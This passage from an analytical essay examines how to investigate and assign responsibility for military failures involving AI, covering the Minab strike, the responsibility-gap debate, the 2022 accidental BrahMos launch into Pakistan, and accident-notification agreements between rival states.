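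There was also an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and discuss disagreements about what a target is. One former intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

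The number of reviews mattered less than whether the reviewers had independent information. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reportedly reviewed the proposed target. If all five groups relied on the same database entry, their reviews gave little more protection than a single review.

If the reporting is accurate, normal accident theory explains Minab poorly, because the main weaknesses were neither new nor unexpected. An analyst had noticed the change, auditors had criticised the database and the software had displayed warnings. High-reliability theory accounts for the staff cuts and the decision to hurry. Ding's approach leads investigators to the unconnected tools and the delayed replacement for MIDB. However, nobody has shown that MARS ran late because its developers ignored its users, so the case supports Ding's advice to examine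 procurement more strongly than it supports the claim about waterfall development.

The inquiry's original plan may not have reached that far. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* describes interviews with everyone involved, "from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike", which doesn't clearly include the people responsible for the databases. Investigators seem to have widened the inquiry later, since officials told Bloomberg they were examining why nobody had updated the site's classification.

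Investigators also need to decide where to stop tracing causes. Almost any failure can be traced back to a budget or an old contract, but a cause that remote suggests no particular repair. A sensible place to stop is a decision that someone could have made differently with the information available at the time. At Minab there were several such decisions between 2019 and 2026. Choosing only the earliest, as many tools for tracing AI failures do, would leave the later ones uncorrected.

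### Keeping the evidence and showing it

Investigators can test these explanations only if the evidence survives. *Algorithmic Fratricide* recommends that contracts require unalterable logs of what sensors and models received, so that investigators can tell whether a model, a sensor or a human procedure failed. For a case like Minab, they would also need the database entry as it stood when commanders approved the target, the warnings displayed that day, and the names of those who dismissed them. They would need the February version of Maven too, because Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A test of the current software could find a safeguard that was missing in February.

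Investigators should begin interviews early, because memories change, as they did for some of the pilots who saw the false engine-fire message. They should also record when each person learned something, separately from when it happened. The school's new walls were visible by 2017, for example, but investigators would still need to find out who had seen a picture of them by February 2026.

Protecting an inquiry can conflict with preventing the next accident. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages, the last of which is a full review of the intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike, but the third had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources add that CENTCOM restricted access to the interviews, although commanders still launching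 strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and could not run alongside it, but one of the sources disagreed. A force could reduce the conflict between these aims by issuing urgent technical warnings, such as "records of this type may be years out of date", while keeping the testimony confidential.

The terms of an inquiry also limit what it can find. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, the Army's investigation recommended no disciplinary action. International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports an official's explanation that the investigation had examined the facts and circumstances, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. The recommendation therefore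 does not show that nobody was to blame.

The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers. Journalists obtained the unpublished report, which was nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, and found sworn statements that contradicted this conclusion. Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* describes soldiers who had asked for a counter-drone system but did not get one. One soldier was told that the system was "not a priority" for the site. A published summary containing only the conclusion would have left out the evidence against it.

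## Assigning responsibility and explaining the failure to other states

Finding a cause and deciding who must answer for it are different tasks, so the Army's Kuwait inquiry could leave misconduct to another type of inquiry. To assign responsibility, a court or a superior asks whether someone had a duty, could have known of the danger and could have acted on it. The captain of the USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018, although other people had designed the steering controls that contributed to the ship's collision.

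### Who could have known and who could have acted

Suppose the example chain has reported two missiles that do not exist. The detection model misclassified a gas fire as a missile plume, the fusion model counted that detection three times, and the language model wrote "confirm". The duty officer called a threat conference.

| Candidate | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
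|---|---|---|
| Operator (the duty officer) | What the screen showed, and whether a radar should have had a track | Could have telephoned the radar site first |
| Commander | How crews used the summaries, and any complaints about them | Training, staffing, the rules for calling a conference |
| Integrator (the company that connected the components) | That three routes could carry the same detection | The rule for combining reports |
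| Model developer | That the training images included few gas fires | The images, or a written limit on the model's use |
| Data owner | Where each report came from and how old it was | The labels on the reports |
| State | That nobody could test the network against a real attack | Whether to field it, and with what backup |

Few of those involved had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the failure. The developer knew about the training images but may not have known that the satellite watched a gas field. The integrator could have prevented the triple counting only if the data owner had labelled the reports. Each can truthfully blame another party, much as Palantir did over the data behind the Minab strike. The duty officer is the easiest to hold responsible because their decision came last, but they had only a few minutes to act and could not see anything upstream.

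A contract can partly settle who is responsible before a failure occurs by making the integrator answer for the whole network's output. An integrator would probably accept that only if it could inspect the other vendors' components.

### What the law requires

A state's responsibility under international law depends less on diagnosing the malfunction than other kinds of responsibility do. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. If a missile crosses a border, the injured state therefore doesn't have to show whether the hardware, an AI model or an officer was at fault. A false alarm that never leaves the warning centre would usually breach no obligation to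 anyone abroad.

The state that fired could plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that knowingly fielded a network it could not diagnose would have trouble showing that neither exception applied. States can also settle without agreeing on fault. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

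In international criminal law, command responsibility makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes only if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The prosecutor must therefore prove that a subordinate committed a crime. An officer who honestly believed a false summary probably did not commit one, and software cannot commit crimes. Without a subordinate's crime, the prosecutor can only charge the commander over the commander's own conduct, such as negligence, and must prove that the commander had a duty and failed to meet it.

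Some writers would apply the idea of command earlier, when a force adopts a system. *Meaningful human command* (2023) maintains that military units, whether human or machine, must be under the command of a legally recognised member of the armed forces. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which deals with civilian harm by human-AI teams, says a responsible commander must understand the purpose, capabilities and limitations of the weapons they use. A commander could fail to meet this second requirement on a system's first day of service, before anything went wrong.

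Claims against contractors depend most on a diagnosis. The claimant normally has to show that the product was defective, or that the company was careless or broke its contract, and that this caused the harm. Both are hard to prove if every component met its specification and the harm came from the combination. American law also gives military suppliers a defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A learned model's only specification is often an error rate, and it is doubtful whether that would count as reasonably precise.

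Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the cruiser's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat, so it did not have to decide whether the displays were badly designed.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the rules of evidence are only part of the difficulty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user. The user is then responsible for what the machine does within its specification, and the maker is responsible for any departure from it. A machine that keeps learning in service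 changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the method will eventually minimise the average wait, but could not have foreseen that delay. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of the design. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

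The argument is weaker for a model whose parameters are fixed before it enters service, because the maker can test the same model that the force will use. It is stronger for an agent with persistent memory, which can reach a state that developers did not deliver and testers did not examine. The fusion model was in such a state at 08:00, when it relied on its own entry "launcher deployed".

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. He argues that blaming the designers becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more independent, and that nobody can punish a machine. Blaming the officer who ordered its use would sometimes make that officer "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Because Sparrow holds that somebody must be answerable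 for killing in war, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Several replies trace responsibility to an earlier decision. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the commander in Sparrow's case keeps control and can be blamed, because nothing would have happened had the commander not activated the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can resolve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

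The start-button reply shows that somebody made a choice, but not that the person could have foreseen the result, and Matthias requires knowledge as well as choice. The reply also applies poorly to a warning centre, where the network runs day and night and nobody starts it just before a failure. The nearest equivalent to pressing the button is the decision to field the network, or to let officers rely on it.

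That decision is a better answer to Matthias because the people who make it can foresee the kind of error, even if they cannot foresee when it will happen. The officials who approve the example chain know that it will sometimes mistake a harmless heat source for a missile. If they also know that no officer could trace such a mistake in time, they have accepted that risk on other people's behalf. It is fair to ask them what backup they provided and why they thought it was enough.

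This closes most of the gap, but there isn't always someone to blame. The officials may have made a reasonable choice, for instance if the old system made more mistakes. They would then owe an explanation, compensation and a repair, but wouldn't necessarily have to lose their jobs. A blank check guarantees that someone is on record as responsible. It is probably most useful before any failure, because a general who has to sign one has a strong reason to ask for complete logs and a way to switch the network off. After a failure, an inquiry could end too soon because there is already someone to dismiss.

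### The missile that landed in Pakistan

The best-documented recent case of one nuclear-armed state explaining a failure to another followed the accidental launch of an Indian missile. Published accounts do not attribute any part of the failure to AI. The political scientist Christopher Clary writes in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* (War on the Rocks) that it may have been the first time one nuclear power accidentally fired a cruise or ballistic missile into another's territory.

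Shortly after sunset on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's military tracked a fast object near the Indian city of Sirsa. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, and it carried no warhead. The missile flew south-west, turned right towards Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu less than seven minutes after launch. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) puts the crash about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and says it damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

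India said nothing publicly for two days. Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March. On 11 March India's defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and said it had ordered an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Several media accounts indicated that India had not used the hotline between the two armies.

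On 12 March Pakistan rejected this "simplistic explanation" and asked for a joint investigation, since the missile had landed on its soil. Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* lists Pakistan's questions, which included why the missile had not destroyed itself, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it. Pakistan's national security adviser doubted that the launch was accidental.

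India's account then changed. On 15 March the defence minister told parliament that the release had happened during an inspection and called the missile system very reliable, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022). The next day a large Indian newspaper attributed the release to a simulation exercise. In August the Air Force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them.

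More detail emerged when one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Economic Times reported that the Air Force told the court the connectors joining the combat missiles to the launcher's junction box had stayed attached. The Air Force now attributed what had been called a "technical malfunction" to the conduct of its personnel. It blamed the convoy commander for not making sure that the connectors were disconnected before a road move, and said the combat crew had failed to stop the launcher's commander from launching the missile.

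Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, disputes the finding. He says an air commodore and a squadron leader overrode safety messages on the screen, including a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. He also says the procedure had "blatant gaps and ambiguities" about who had to disconnect the missiles after a health check, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). The Air Force calls the accusations against the air commodore baseless, and says Sharma was in the launcher and saw what the operations officer was doing. In May 2024 the Delhi High Court listed the case, *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), for a hearing that November.

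In both versions, one crew's mistakes during an inspection were enough to fire a live missile from the launcher. Dismissing three officers does not show whether another crew could do the same. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs raised this objection the day after the dismissals in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), which accused India of covering up systemic faults "beneath the veneer of individual human error". The objection is sound, although Pakistan had an obvious interest in making it.

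A year after the launch, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023) that India had still not shared its findings. It accused India of breaching the UN Charter and cited the articles on state responsibility. That accusation does not depend on whether Sharma or the Air Force is right about the connectors.

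### The first hour

A government might claim a malfunction after a real accident or after a deliberate launch it wished to disown, so the claim is weak evidence of an accident. Suppose Pakistan initially thought an accident and a deliberate launch were equally likely, and expected India to claim a malfunction after 90% of accidents and 75% of deliberate launches. By Bayes' rule, the claim would multiply the odds of an accident by 1.2 (90/75), raising the probability from 50% to about 55%. Seeing India's other forces stay in their bases would be stronger evidence if Pakistan expected this after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate launches. That observation alone would multiply the odds by 8, raising the probability from 50% to about 89%.

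In March 2022 the most persuasive evidence was of this second kind. The analyst Frank O'Donnell points out in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* that India had fired one missile instead of dozens, and that there were no matching troop movements or intercepted messages. Pakistan's confidence may still have been fragile. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), reports later surfaced that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike and held back.

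Confidence in the safeguards also made the accident harder to believe. An Atlantic Council article argued that a commander must have removed the locks and used the launch codes, because modern protections seemed to leave no other explanation. Strategic Air Command had made a similar inference in 1961 because it believed its telephone lines were separate. When a minister calls a missile system very reliable while explaining that it misfired, a rival will find it difficult to believe both statements.

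A state can report what it knows about a malfunction before it knows the cause. India could have said within the hour that one unarmed missile had left a launcher without orders, when and where this happened, that no other launch was under way, and that it would call again at a fixed time. The flight was so short that the call would probably have come after the crash, but Pakistan was still deciding how to respond. The defence minister said that India learned only later where the missile had landed. India could have left the impact point out of its message, so this does not explain why it sent none for two days.

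A caller who leaves out the cause does not have to retract it later. "Technical malfunction" was probably a guess or a placeholder in March, but the August finding made it look like a false statement.

AI would make it harder for states to discuss a military failure with each other. Fujimoto and Benz argue that states normally resolve misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. After an AI failure, a government might be unable to explain what happened or to promise that it would not happen again. This worry is reasonable, although the 2022 case suggests that a simple explanation may not help much either. Pakistan still wanted to verify the cause for itself, even though connectors left attached are easy to understand.

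### Accident agreements and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem during the Cold War. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one. In September 1971 they signed the agreement reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each side must notify the other immediately of three kinds of event, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

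- an accidental, unauthorised or "any other unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation
- the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications

The word "unexplained" suits AI failures because it obliges a state to report an event before it has a diagnosis. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side undertakes to act in ways that reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and either may ask the other for information. Each government judges for itself whether there was a risk of war, which weakens the obligation. States could also dispute whether it covers a fusion model that reports a nonexistent missile, since no sensor has detected an unidentified object.

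The agreement has no expiry date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, but messages about accidents do not depend on it. The two countries also have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange treaty notifications and can send other messages. Staff test the line with human contact every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

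India and Pakistan had several agreements in 2022, but none fitted the accidental missile launch well. A 1991 agreement on airspace requires each side to investigate an inadvertent violation promptly and inform the other's air force of the results without delay. Clary thinks India broke it by staying silent. But a duty to send results is weaker than a duty to call at once, because a government can say that it is still investigating. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) mentions a 2005 agreement on giving notice of missile tests, which covers planned flights of ballistic missiles and so could not have applied to an accidental cruise missile launch.

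The agreement that came closest to covering the BrahMos incident was the 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. It requires immediate notice of a nuclear weapon accident that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war, and names the hotlines to use. India could have argued that an unarmed BrahMos was not a nuclear weapon. The agreement also runs for only five years at a time. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that India and Pakistan extended it until 2022.

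Clary suggests guidance systems that point by default at empty land, such as the Thar desert, and a secure line for nuclear matters, an idea already discussed for almost two decades. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* tests five measures, including incident notification, against the 2022 case. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on how to communicate about AI failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. In 2026 this was a recommendation to governments and researchers, without a draft text.

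The simplest notification rule would be modeled on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. A state would call the other side whenever it suspected that a software fault had led its forces to fire, move or raise their alert level, even if it didn't know which component was responsible. The call would reveal little, because the other side can often see the missile or the bombers anyway.

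### Disclosure and secrecy

Explaining why a malfunction happened is riskier than reporting that it happened. Suppose a government told a rival that its detection model mistakes certain gas fires for rocket plumes. The rival would then know how to set off false alarms, or where to launch a missile so that officers would dismiss the warning. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the general objection that a state can cause instability by revealing weaknesses an adversary could exploit. A joint investigation of the BrahMos launch would have shown Pakistani officers how an Indian launcher works.

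Secrecy also has drawbacks. India withheld its inquiry's findings from Pakistan, but its lawyers described the connectors in court and newspapers printed what they said. Pakistan could therefore read much of the explanation without India getting any credit for offering it. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the same court that the misfire could have led to war, as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports.

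The two aims conflict less if a state discloses information in stages. It can report the event at once and describe the precautions it has taken within days. It can withhold the trigger until engineers have repaired the fault, when knowing about it is much less useful to an enemy. The 2007 agreement also protects what a state discloses, because neither side may pass on what it learns to a third country without consent, except on matters of environment, public health or safety. For AI systems, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states agree beforehand which parts, such as code, training data or logs, inspectors may see. Rivals would find this hard to negotiate, and nearly impossible if they began immediately after an accident.

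Punishment also affects disclosure. A government can tell another state the truth in the first hour only if the crew at the launcher or warning screen has reported it up the chain of command. If crews expect that the first person to admit a mistake will lose their job, they and their commanders have a reason to wait. A force could protect people who report promptly from punishment, except in cases of deliberate or reckless conduct, and still hold the officials who fielded the system accountable.
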